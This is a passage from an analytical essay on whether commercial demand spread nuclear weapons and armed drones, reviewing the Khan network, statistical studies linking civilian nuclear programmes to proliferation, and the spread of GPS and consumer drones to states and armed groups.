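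The clearest effect of commercial demand came from medicine. Hospitals use a short-lived isotope for imaging, and producers made its parent, molybdenum-99, by irradiating highly enriched uranium. To keep bomb material out of trade, Congress in 1992 allowed exports of such uranium only to foreign users who promised to switch to low-enriched material once they could. The big isotope makers resisted, and a few firms got the rule reopened. In 2003 the Canadian producer Nordion and an American company backed an exemption that nearly passed, and in 2005 Congress relaxed the rule for producers in Canada and Europe. Highly enriched uranium was still the cheaper way to make the isotope in 2017, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Exports for isotope production were small compared with those of the 1960s, when American shipments of highly enriched uranium peaked at nearly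 three tonnes a year.

### Thirty-one countries with reactors, nine with weapons

On 1 July 2026, the world had 411 working power reactors in 31 countries, according to the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, as reported in LB.ua's Ukrainian news article *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear energy is having a global revival 40 years after Chernobyl* (2026) reports that nuclear power supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity. Bangladesh is about to become the 32nd country with a working power reactor. Its first reactor supplied power to the grid on 17 November 2026, but only in a trial run that may last many months, according to *Rooppur nuclear plant feeds national grid for first time* (2026).

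Nine states had nuclear weapons at the start of 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that they held about 12,187 warheads in total, according to The Indian Express' *India deploys active nuclear warheads*. All of them except Israel and North Korea also have power reactors. Another 24 countries run nuclear power stations but don't have nuclear weapons. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons can therefore spread separately, but it takes statistical studies to examine whether civilian programmes made weapons more likely.

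The market for power reactors remains small and very political. Worldwide, 104 reactors started up between 2006 and 2025, and 106 closed. LB.ua reports that all but one of the 52 reactors on which construction began between 2020 and 2025 were projects of the Chinese or Russian nuclear industry. The sixteen reactors that joined the grid between 2023 and 2025 took almost eleven years to build on average, and none met its original schedule. With so few orders and such slow construction, reactor makers have little chance to lower their costs through experience.

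State finance still decides many sales. A Russian state loan covers 90% of the roughly $13 billion cost of Bangladesh's two reactors, according to Reuters' *Bangladesh's first nuclear plant starts supplying power, builder Rosatom says* (2026). Real demand for electricity may now be growing. The International Energy Agency counts more than 50 countries with nuclear plans or an interest in new reactors, and cites energy security, electrification and data centres among the reasons, according to AllAfrica's *Nigeria Among Over 50 Countries Eyeing Nuclear Power Development*. Development banks are becoming more involved in the financing, so these projects will also depend partly on public money.

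### The Khan network

The most notorious leak of nuclear technology began at Urenco, a commercial consortium of Dutch, British and German interests that enriched uranium for power stations. It used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that need far less space and energy than the older American method. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani who worked as a technical translator at its plant in the Netherlands, stole centrifuge plans and took them to Pakistan. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Pakistan's centrifuge project dates from 1976 and became more important in 1978, when American pressure stopped the country's plan to produce plutonium.

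Khan bought parts and equipment abroad through a smuggling network, then used it to sell to others. In the usual account, he greatly sped up proliferation. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015), which tracks nuclear programmes, credits him with obtaining the technology and goods for an enrichment plant at Kahuta when Pakistan had almost no industry that could make them. His network then gave substantial help to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and tried to sell to Iraq, South Africa and Syria.

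Montgomery draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. Urenco had abandoned the stolen design before Khan took it. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not explain the choice of materials and dimensions. Pakistan had been developing a simpler centrifuge, but dropped it for Khan's and had to redo its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that Pakistan's eventual design took six years, compared with an average of two years for simpler home-grown programmes. Khan's customers received the same difficult machine, often as used or broken parts.

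| Recipient | What happened, according to Montgomery |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | Gave up its simpler centrifuge for the stolen design, which took six years to complete |
| Libya | Never had a working programme, and may have wanted one mainly as a bargaining chip |
| Iran | Recognised that the original centrifuge was poor, but first tested one of a new design only in 2009 |
| North Korea | Chose a better Pakistani model and probably made the parts itself by 2009; its first bomb, in 2006, used plutonium |

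The network also exposed its customers, because they all needed the same parts and intelligence services learned what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they tracked parts from the factory onwards, which made it possible to intercept them aboard the ship *BBC China*. That December, Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes. Knowledge of the design later helped saboteurs attack Iran's centrifuges, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan’s Nuclear Weapons* describes how Pakistan strengthened its export controls after the revelations of 2004.

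Montgomery's case is strong for Libya and fairly strong for Iran. It is weaker for Pakistan, because the two-year average comes from other countries, and a state with so little industry might have needed much longer to build even a simple machine. For North Korea, the date of the first bomb is an incomplete measure. Khan's help did not bring forward the first test, but Montgomery accepts that the centrifuges have probably enlarged the country's arsenal. Western agencies also failed to make good use of a warning there, an order for aluminium tubes of telltale dimensions.

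In *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), Montgomery concluded that Iran, North Korea and Libya had not significantly cut their development times. Such customers lacked tacit knowledge and so depended on a central supplier. Montgomery therefore recommended that governments pressure suppliers such as Pakistan.

Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he explains that technology was once a barrier, but that this barrier eroded in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering and manufacturing tools improved. By his count, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with a minimum of people and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Most of the countries that could have built weapons, including Italy and Sweden, did not, which Kemp attributes largely to their security, their foreign ties and international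 norms. The remaining barrier is the ability to run a research programme, which Libya lacked and Iraq may have lacked too.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that a competent state can build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials, and that a secret programme to build one is enormously difficult to detect. If Kemp is right, the theft from Urenco mattered less than it seemed. General industrial progress, much of it paid for by civilian customers with no interest in uranium, may have done more to spread this capability than the nuclear trade did. The protection that Montgomery finds in the Khan case would also be weaker, because intelligence services caught Khan's customers shopping abroad, and a state building its own basic centrifuge would not need to do that.

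## Did civilian nuclear programmes lead to more nuclear weapons?

Political scientists have tested this question against the historical record, with apparently contradictory results. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) concluded that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely both to start a weapons programme and to finish one. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power stations were not significantly more likely to do either. Much of the conflict arises because the two studies counted different things. The rest may be impossible to settle, because only seventeen countries sought nuclear weapons between 1954, when the first power reactor joined a grid, and 2009.

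### Counting agreements

Fuhrmann argues that civilian nuclear help can tempt a country to seek weapons. It leaves the country with trained scientists, dual-use equipment and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make a bomb look cheaper and more feasible. A government that had no interest in weapons when it ordered a research reactor may reconsider ten years later, when a neighbour has become threatening.

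Fuhrmann's 2008 doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, tested this with the 2,000-odd cooperation agreements that he also used to study suppliers' motives. For each country in each year, he counted the agreements it had signed so far that entitled it to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. He used a running total because nobody can take knowledge back. Israel's 1981 air raid wrecked Iraq's reactor, for example, but Iraq's scientists kept what they had learned. He then fitted a Cox model, a standard tool for studying how long it takes until something happens. It estimates the factor by which each characteristic of a country multiplies its hazard, which is roughly the chance that a country without a weapons programme starts one in a given year.

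With wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and political system held constant, each additional agreement raised the hazard of starting a weapons programme by 11% and the hazard of acquiring weapons by 12%. Other factors had much larger effects. A long-running rivalry with another state raised the hazard of starting a programme by 868%, and industrial capacity, defined as producing steel domestically and being able to generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity, raised it by 325%. But the effect of agreements accumulates. Argentina had 15 in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year it began its programme. Fuhrmann puts the resulting rise in its hazard at 88%, which is eight times 11%. The figure should be about 130%, because increases in a Cox model multiply.

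These estimates are not very robust. In the full model, the estimate for starting a programme is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although it reaches the usual 5% with another published list of programme dates. It also depends heavily on the controls, without which each agreement adds less than 2%. And the same percentage increase can't apply to every agreement. Luxembourg had 63 agreements by 2000. At 11% each, they would make it several hundred times as likely to start a weapons programme as an otherwise identical country with none. Presumably the first few agreements matter much more than later ones, or many of Luxembourg's were joint European deals that brought it very little.

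The 2009 article also finds that the effect is stronger when a country faces security threats, and that it extends to help suppliers tend to consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann used India and Pakistan as case studies, and India fits well. Canadian cooperation began in 1955, so India had nuclear know-how before China's 1964 nuclear test posed a threat. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) points out that India's programme turned towards weapons after that test. The plutonium for India's own test in 1974 came from a research reactor supplied as aid.

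Pakistan is a more mixed case. Like India, it used its energy programme to justify building plants that later made bomb material, according to Miller. But its first power reactor started up in December 1972, eleven months after Pakistan launched its weapons programme, and some of the most important help it received was not civilian.

### Help with the dangerous steps

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covers only what he calls sensitive assistance, which means help with designing or building nuclear weapons, supplies of significant quantities of weapon-grade material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants that could produce it. Research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges do not count. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance between 1958 and 1997, the same twelve whose mixed results Montgomery describes.

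Kroenig found that receiving sensitive nuclear assistance raised a country's hazard of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%, or by 338% when he compared only states that already had a weapons programme. When he matched recipients with non-recipients that were similar in wealth, industry, rivalries and other respects, the increase was more than 1,200%.

Israel and Pakistan both received direct help with their nuclear weapons programmes from other states. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers watch French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design between 1981 and 1986, and Chinese technicians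 stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. They could pass on tacit knowledge that Khan's stolen centrifuge plans lacked.

The percentages are less certain than the case histories. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's result held when he removed each of the three in turn. But Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler report in *Replication data for: Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation* that the result disappears once the model includes broader measures of a state's capacity. This objection is serious because Kroenig's control for industry is a yes-or-no threshold, which does not distinguish a great power from a country that has just crossed it. France's help to Israel plainly mattered, but it is much less certain whether sensitive assistance multiplies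 the risk by about eight, by about four or by something smaller.

The IAEA also provides technical aid, which Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). According to Miller's summary, they found that states that received this aid for the fuel cycle (the steps from uranium mining to the handling of spent fuel) were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The finding is awkward for the IAEA because it runs the safeguards. Miller also lists the paper among several that found a surprisingly weak association between nuclear weapons and nuclear energy programmes themselves.

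### Counting power reactors

Miller asked a narrower question than Fuhrmann. He defined an energy programme as a power reactor in operation or under construction, which excludes research reactors. He defined pursuit of nuclear weapons as taking important steps towards them, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use.

Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons, including several in dangerous regions, such as Finland, Japan, and East and West Germany. Of the seventeen countries that pursued weapons after 1954, ten had an energy programme at some point during the attempt. The energy programme came before the weapons programme in only five of them: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Only Argentina had a power reactor running when its weapons programme began, and scholars still disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted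 a bomb.

Miller then compared the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme in countries with and without reactors. Each observation is one country in one year between 1954 and 2000. The last column below is calculated from his percentages.

| | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | Observations | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 592 | 1 |
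| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 5,606 | 14 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 | 4 |
| Neither | 0.20% | 5,418 | 11 |

Both comparisons in the table are weak evidence because they rest on very few programme starts in countries with a working reactor: one in the first and four in the second (last column). The top two rows suggest that reactors make no difference. The bottom two suggest that reactors may raise the risk. Over thirty years, 0.51% a year with a reactor adds up to a chance of about 14%, and 0.20% a year without one to about 6%. If reactors had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten (p = 0.10).

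Countries with reactors are also richer and more industrial, which could explain the gap. Once Miller controlled for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high with an energy programme as without one, and the difference was far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by 7.24 in the same model. He ran nine models with different measures of energy programmes and different controls. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons in seven of them, and the effect was not significant at the 5% level in any of the nine.

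A statistically insignificant result does not rule out an effect, particularly with so few cases. Before any controls for wealth and industry, Miller's broadest measure gives a coefficient of 1.0 with a p-value of 0.09. A rough calculation from those two numbers shows that the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall in the odds to a more than eightfold rise. Miller admits that his tests have limited statistical power, but answers that most of his estimates are small and negative, and that other scholars have found more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of proliferation in similar data. However, finding that many predictors of so rare an event is also a reason to distrust significant results, including Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's.

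Dropping a single country can also change the result. Iran began building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975, but work stopped during its war with Iraq, and the weapons programme started during that war. Miller nevertheless codes Iran as having an energy programme at the time. Dropping Iran lowers the coefficient from 1.0 to 0.76 and raises the p-value from 0.09 to 0.26.

North Korea matters more when asking whether countries that sought weapons were more likely to get them if they had an energy programme. Four of the nine with one succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), against three of the eight without (China, Israel and North Korea). North Korea had kept its own reactors secret for years, and satellite pictures showed no power lines connected to them. An international consortium began building it a power reactor in 2002 but halted a year later. Miller therefore counts it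 among the countries without an energy programme, which seems right. Moving it to the other group would change the count to five of ten against two of seven, a larger advantage for countries with energy programmes but still not a statistically significant one. Other scholars' lists of weapons programmes mostly show no advantage, whichever group North Korea is in.

### Why a power station can get in the way of a bomb

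Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build. He argues that two political restraints offset this advantage, and that governments worried about proliferation created much of both.

The first is that an energy programme makes a weapons effort easier to detect. A country with one buys regularly from foreign firms, which gives intelligence agencies chances to gather information. They can also watch its reactors and research centres, which usually have inspectors on site. A country that wants to build a bomb unnoticed may do better with a secret centrifuge plant of the kind Kemp describes, which needs no reactor. Iraq worked secretly on enrichment in the 1980s. The CIA reported in 1983 that it could identify no Iraqi weapons programme, and judged that a weapons capability by the 1990s would depend on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor. Iraq was probably only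 a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

For broader evidence, Miller used sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries' weapons programmes. Montgomery and a colleague had compared these assessments with what later became known about the programmes.

| American assessment of the weapons programme | Country had an energy programme | Country had none |
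|---|---|---|
| Too low | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| About right | 37.1% | 33.3% |
| Too high | 48.1% | 15.2% |

Analysts were more suspicious of countries with reactors but hardly more accurate about them, and nearly half the time they were too suspicious. That suspicion still helps to prevent proliferation, since a government that overestimates a threat is unlikely to ignore it, but "easier detection" overstates the benefit. The declassified files may also be unrepresentative, because agencies choose what to release.

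Suspicion led to sanctions and restrictions on technology sales. Countries with nuclear energy programmes were under American nonproliferation sanctions in 29% of the years in which they pursued weapons, compared with 8.9% for countries without such programmes. In the 1970s the United States also opposed sales of reprocessing or enrichment technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, which the parties said were for nuclear energy. In every case it stopped the sale at least in part or obtained tighter safeguards.

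The second restraint is dependence on foreign suppliers. Most nuclear power stations use light water reactors, which need enriched fuel. In 2017 only twelve countries made the fuel rods for these reactors, while thirty-one had working power programmes. A country that imports its fuel risks losing that supply, and possibly much of its electricity, if it builds a bomb.

Taiwan is Miller's clearest example. When its officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over the nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat, and Canada also warned that it would withhold reactors unless Seoul gave up a planned reprocessing plant. In Japan, nuclear industry officials opposed even discussing a bomb after North Korea's 2006 test, because the discussion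 might harm their plans to reprocess spent fuel.

Sweden's nuclear energy programme began as a route to the bomb. In the late 1940s, planners intended to build reactors that would generate electricity and also make plutonium. But the heavy water for these reactors came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of the agreement between the two countries. By 1963, officials had concluded that light water reactors made more financial sense. These produced plutonium less suited to weapons, and their fuel had to come from the United States, subject to inspections. The United States deliberately kept the price of that fuel low. Commercial considerations, helped by American pricing, moved the programme away from weapons.

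Miller calls these easy cases for his argument, since all four countries were allies or friends of the United States. In Taiwan and South Korea, Washington also threatened to withdraw military protection, which may well have mattered more than fuel supplies. The restraints did not hold everywhere. France chose a reactor design that made plutonium without foreign supplies, and finished its bomb before the United States adopted a tougher policy in the mid-1960s. American analysts mostly underestimated South Africa despite its energy programme, and its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb. Dependence also restrains a government only if the supplier is willing to cut it off, and the United States sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived the penalties when it wanted other things from them.

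### Agreements are not reactors

Fuhrmann counted agreements promising any kind of nuclear help, while Miller counted only power reactors on which construction had begun. More than twenty countries signed an agreement related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, five of the seven countries that sought weapons without an energy programme. If these five signed before they turned to weapons, they support Fuhrmann's finding. Miller's data record them as countries that started weapons programmes without a power reactor. Both codings are correct, but they push the results in opposite directions.

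The restraints also affect large programmes more than small ones. A government loses little if a training scheme or research grant is withdrawn, and such help attracts less attention than a power station. A country can therefore gain useful knowledge from modest assistance without facing much pressure. This would explain why agreements and IAEA aid are linked to weapons but power reactors are not, although nobody has tested the explanation directly.

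Reverse causation is a bigger problem for the studies that found a link. In Fuhrmann's data, states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian nuclear help. This directly affects his 12% figure for acquisition, because a country stays in that sample until it has a weapon. It matters less for the 11% figure, because countries leave that sample when their weapons programme begins. But a government may want a bomb for years before its cabinet decides to pursue one. Miller measured reactors one year before the start of a weapons programme, which is hardly long enough to account for early planning like Sweden's.

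Other biases could hide a real effect of reactors. Suppliers may refuse to build them for the most worrying customers, as happened with Libya. Countries that build reactors may also be less interested in weapons to begin with, and Miller finds that they more often have a nuclear-armed ally. He controls for alliances and rivalries, but not for what leaders privately want.

### Close to a bomb without building one

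A count of nuclear-armed states leaves out countries that could build a weapon but have not, a condition called nuclear latency. According to data Miller cites, 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. Latency can bring some of the benefits of a bomb, such as bargaining power and perhaps some deterrence.

Miller replies that a country without nuclear weapons cannot start a nuclear war, and that the restraints are a large part of why these countries stopped where they did. Both points are fair, but they mean that part of the good record depends on decisions that governments can reverse. If they do, a country with a working enrichment plant could build weapons much faster than one starting from nothing.

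In 2020, Brewer and colleagues listed seven trends that might change such decisions over the following ten to twenty years, including growing regional threats, allies' declining trust in American protection, the rise of authoritarian leaders and the weakening of sanctions. Only one trend concerns nuclear commerce, and there they worry that the United States sells too little. Customers who buy from China or Russia often accept fewer nonproliferation conditions, and the United States loses insight into their programmes and the ability to cut off their supplies. In 2017, American vendors had export sales for only four of the sixty reactors under construction. Chinese and Russian industry has since accounted for nearly all new projects.

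Countries that buy reactors from Russia also have less reason to enrich or reprocess, because Russia has long supplied the fuel for the reactors it exports and taken back the spent fuel. China's record is worse. It transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to Algeria, Iran and Pakistan, though it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and its exports became more cautious. How well the second restraint works from now on will depend mainly on these two governments.

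### Trade or state aid?

The transfers that did most to spread nuclear weapons were hardly commercial. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig finds that states supply sensitive technology when it will constrain an enemy without threatening themselves, and he rejects the common assumption that they sell it because they need the money. Recipients often paid little or nothing. The Soviet Union "loaned" China key parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland.

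Civilian commerce did provide cover for weapons programmes. In the 1970s, nuclear power gave buyers a respectable reason to ask for reprocessing and enrichment plants, and some scholars argue that competition between suppliers lowers export standards. Medical equipment can also provide cover. A lithotripter, which breaks up kidney stones without surgery, needs a high-precision electronic switch that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. Fuhrmann recounts that Iraq ordered several of these machines in 1998, when a United Nations embargo still allowed it to import medical goods, and asked for 120 extra switches as spare parts. Germany authorised the export of the machines, but the spare switches never arrived. The size of the order had exposed Iraq's purpose, but such an order would have been harder to notice in a market that sold these switches by the million.

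Electricity is the closest thing to ordinary commercial demand in this history, and power reactors have the weakest statistical link to weapons of any factor these researchers measured. There are so few cases that a moderate effect could exist without being detected. Industrial capacity had a large and consistent effect. It raised the hazard of starting a weapons programme about fourfold in Fuhrmann's model and the hazard of acquiring weapons about thirtyfold in Kroenig's. Steelworks and power grids are not nuclear technology, and no supplier considered them a proliferation risk. Both planned and market economies built them, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of commerce. It is consistent with Kemp's account of how centrifuges came within reach of more countries.

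## What happened when drones and satellite navigation became consumer goods?

Satellite receivers and small drones are a better test of the effect of commercial demand than nuclear technology, because their makers sell to millions of people they never meet, while nuclear exporters knew each of their customers. The American military built satellite navigation and then gave civilians access to it. Cheap camera drones were sold to hobbyists before armies adopted them.

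### A military signal that anyone can use

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of American satellites that broadcast the time and their positions, which a receiver can use to calculate where it is. The Department of Defense began the programme in 1973 to guide its forces. Anyone beneath the satellites can pick up their signals, so the department encrypted one signal for the armed forces and deliberately added errors to the public one. This feature, known as *Selective Availability*, was meant to protect national security, according to the US government's GPS website.

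The errors left civilian receivers accurate to within 100 metres, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000). That was good enough for a ship on the open ocean, but not for one entering a harbour or for a driver looking for a side street. In the 1990s the US Coast Guard began broadcasting corrections that, near American ports, removed most of the error another branch of government had introduced.

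By May 2000 GPS had more than four million users, in fields including transport, farming, mining and telecommunications. The market was worth $8 billion, and officials expected it to double in three years, according to the White House's *President Clinton* (2000). Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of the civilian signal at midnight on 1 May. Civilian accuracy improved to within 12 metres at least 95% of the time, making the area in which a receiver might be about 70 times smaller. The armed forces had already shown that they could degrade the signal over one region and leave it intact elsewhere. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal.

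Phone makers later put satellite navigation receivers into almost every handset. Russia, China and the European Union now run their own global systems with open signals, so the United States can no longer deny an enemy accurate positioning by degrading GPS alone.

Guidance used to be one of the expensive parts of a long-range weapon. Gyroscopes drift with distance unless built very precisely, whereas a satellite receiver is as accurate after 1,000 km as after one. Cheap receivers therefore let states with modest industries build accurate long-range weapons. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* lists guidance among the advances that are making one-way attack drones, which crash into their targets, more like short-range missiles. An army can jam satellite signals around a likely target, but jamming also disrupts the ships, aircraft and phones that rely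 on them. The US decision in May 2000 to stop degrading civilian GPS signals probably sped up these changes only a little, because correction services already existed and other countries were planning their own satellites.

### From phone parts to a mass market

Demand for phones also created much of the supply of parts for small drones. Phone makers bought tiny cameras, motion sensors, radio chips and light batteries by the hundred million. The same kinds of motion sensor keep a drone level, and a satellite receiver lets it hold its position in wind, so a beginner can fly one within minutes.

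In 2013 the Chinese company DJI sold its first Phantom drone, which had no camera, for $679. In 2024 it sold the Neo, a small drone with a camera, for $199. The first Phantom could fly about 1 km from its pilot, while two of the models DJI sold in 2023 could fly 20 km. Hobbyists and film-makers were the first large market. Farmers, surveyors and power-line inspectors followed, while delivery has remained a smaller business. DJI's main American competitor, 3D Robotics, stopped making consumer drones in 2016 after a price war. Chinese firms now have more than 90% of the world market for consumer drones and about 70% of the market for commercial and civil ones, according to a Colombian military intelligence report described in Infobae's *Colombia registró 442 ataques con drones explosivos* (2026).

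### Islamic State, 2016–2017

Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria, was the first to use consumer drones as weapons on a large scale. In October 2016 a bomb hidden in one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining the drone. By the spring of 2017, during the battle for Mosul, the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month, according to Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018). The general who commanded American special operations recalled a day when the group flew 70 drones and the Iraqi advance almost stopped.

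The drone bombs killed few people relative to the disruption they caused. Military officials believed they had killed more than a dozen people. Injuries were more common, and a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten victims a day.

Islamic State bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers placed some of the orders through businesses they had set up in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain, usually paying by PayPal. But the group also had captured factories, a stock of explosives and a bureaucracy that made its pilots fill in forms after each flight. It had begun planning at least a year before the first deaths. By September 2017, as it was losing its territory, reported sightings of its drones had fallen to seven for the month. Anyone could still buy the same drones, so the drop must owe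 more to the group's loss of land and workshops than to a shortage of supply.

### Ukraine

In February 2022 Ukraine had about 3,000 drones, 99% of which came from China as complete systems. Volunteers bought DJI models in bulk and took them to the front. By 2026 Ukrainian firms were assembling 99% of the country's drones and could produce up to five million first-person-view drones (steered by live video) a year. These figures come from Cat Buchatskiy, of the Ukrainian analytical group Snake Island, in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026). Russia and Ukraine each planned to make more than seven million drones in 2026, according to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026), which takes the Russian figure from Ukraine's defence ministry.

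The same ministry says that Ukrainian drones hit more than a million targets between January and mid-July 2026 and account for about 90% of the Russian targets Ukraine strikes, as Hodunova reports in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*. A government at war has reasons to exaggerate, and some of these targets were drones. But the ministry's spending also suggests that it relies heavily on drones. It signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of the year, twice as much as a year earlier.

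In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann predicted that drones would not play a decisive role in wars between states because air defences could shoot them down. That argument applies better to large, expensive drones than to ones an army can afford to lose by the thousand, though neither side has won the war with these cheaper drones.

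Civilian demand gave Ukraine its first drones and created the industry that makes the parts. Military orders then paid for nearly all of the expansion, so the scale of drone warfare in Ukraine is weak evidence of what a civilian market would have produced by itself.

### Armed groups up to 2026

Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an organisation that records political violence worldwide, found in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state armed groups had used drones in attacks at least once in five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. The total includes gangs and local militias, and it depends partly on how many groups each conflict is split among, since Myanmar's resistance alone consists of hundreds.

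Colombia has unusually many counts of the same attacks.

| Who counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 38 | 149 | – |
| Armed forces and police (drones with explosives) | 108 | 158 | 176 |
| Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a research foundation | 119 | 277 | 318 |
| Ministry of defence | 61 | 333 | – |

The ACLED and ministry figures are from The Guardian (2026), and the foundation's are from Infobae's *Cada 20 horas se registra un ataque con drones* (2026). The counts for 2025 differ by more than a factor of two, so no single number deserves much weight, but every series rises. The foundation attributes 95% of the attacks since 2023 to two organisations. The 442 attacks in the military and police count killed 25 people and wounded 356, or about one death for every 18 attacks.

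In *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (2024), Haugstvedt could verify only 22 drone attacks in Mexico up to 2023, many of them involving the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Officials reported much higher numbers but gave no details that he could check. In the Sahel, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM carried out fewer than ten armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, according to ACLED data in La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026).

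### Shops, sponsors and wars

Haugstvedt's dataset contains 1,122 attacks with armed drones by non-state groups between 2006 and 2023. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9% of them, and the Houthis in Yemen alone carried out 431. They also carried out every recorded attack on commercial shipping and 88% of those on civilian airports. Iran has exported military drones to the Houthis, Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024). Some groups tied to Iran also use consumer models, so the 53.9% figure doesn't measure the share of attacks that used state-supplied drones.

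Large military drones have spread much more slowly than consumer ones. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, by Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, covers a period ending in 2019, during which only eighteen countries had armed drones. CNAS counts 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and 2023, with Turkey making 65% of them. These figures are only loosely comparable with ACLED's 469 groups, because a group is counted after a single attack with a cheap quadcopter, while a state in the CNAS data may have bought a fleet that can stay in the air for many hours. Large drones also need trained crews, and the seller's government has to approve the sale, which fits Horowitz's theory that money and organisation limit the spread of an innovation.

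Government choices matter more in the market for armed drones. The United States restricted its exports under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting states, and China and Turkey filled the gap. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, find that both security threats, such as terrorism, and a country's type of government influenced whether it sought armed drones between 1994 and 2019.

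Chávez and Swed (2020) point out that studies that count only military models miss most of the spread of drones to armed groups. Their later article, *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, notes that armed groups vary widely in whether they adopt commercial drones. Most of these groups could buy one, so availability alone cannot explain the difference.

Civilian demand makes drones cheap, but many of the people who know how to fight with them learned in wars. In Mali, JNIM's first recorded drone strike came in September 2023, ten months before the first by the Tuareg separatists who now call themselves the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA). Yet the separatists became more skilled, while JNIM has shown no new capability for over a year, according to Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*. In a Reuters report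 that Axadle reposted as *African Insurgents Take to the Skies as Aerial Threats Expand*, an FLA spokesman said Ukrainian instructors had trained its members on a 30-day course in 2023. Reuters could not verify who the instructors were, and Ukraine denies helping armed groups. If the account is true, a month with experienced teachers may have mattered more than JNIM's head start, though the FLA also had a larger Chinese-made surveillance drone.

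Early access may also bring only a temporary advantage. In Myanmar, rebels taught themselves drone warfare from YouTube and videos of the war in Ukraine, and for a time they were ahead of the army. The army then began ordering drones in bulk from China. A researcher quoted in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* said the army could order a thousand drones at once while the rebels were trying to get two in three months. In the first eight weeks of 2026, the army carried out 40 recorded drone strikes, compared with 12 by the resistance's People's Defence Forces, according to Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026).

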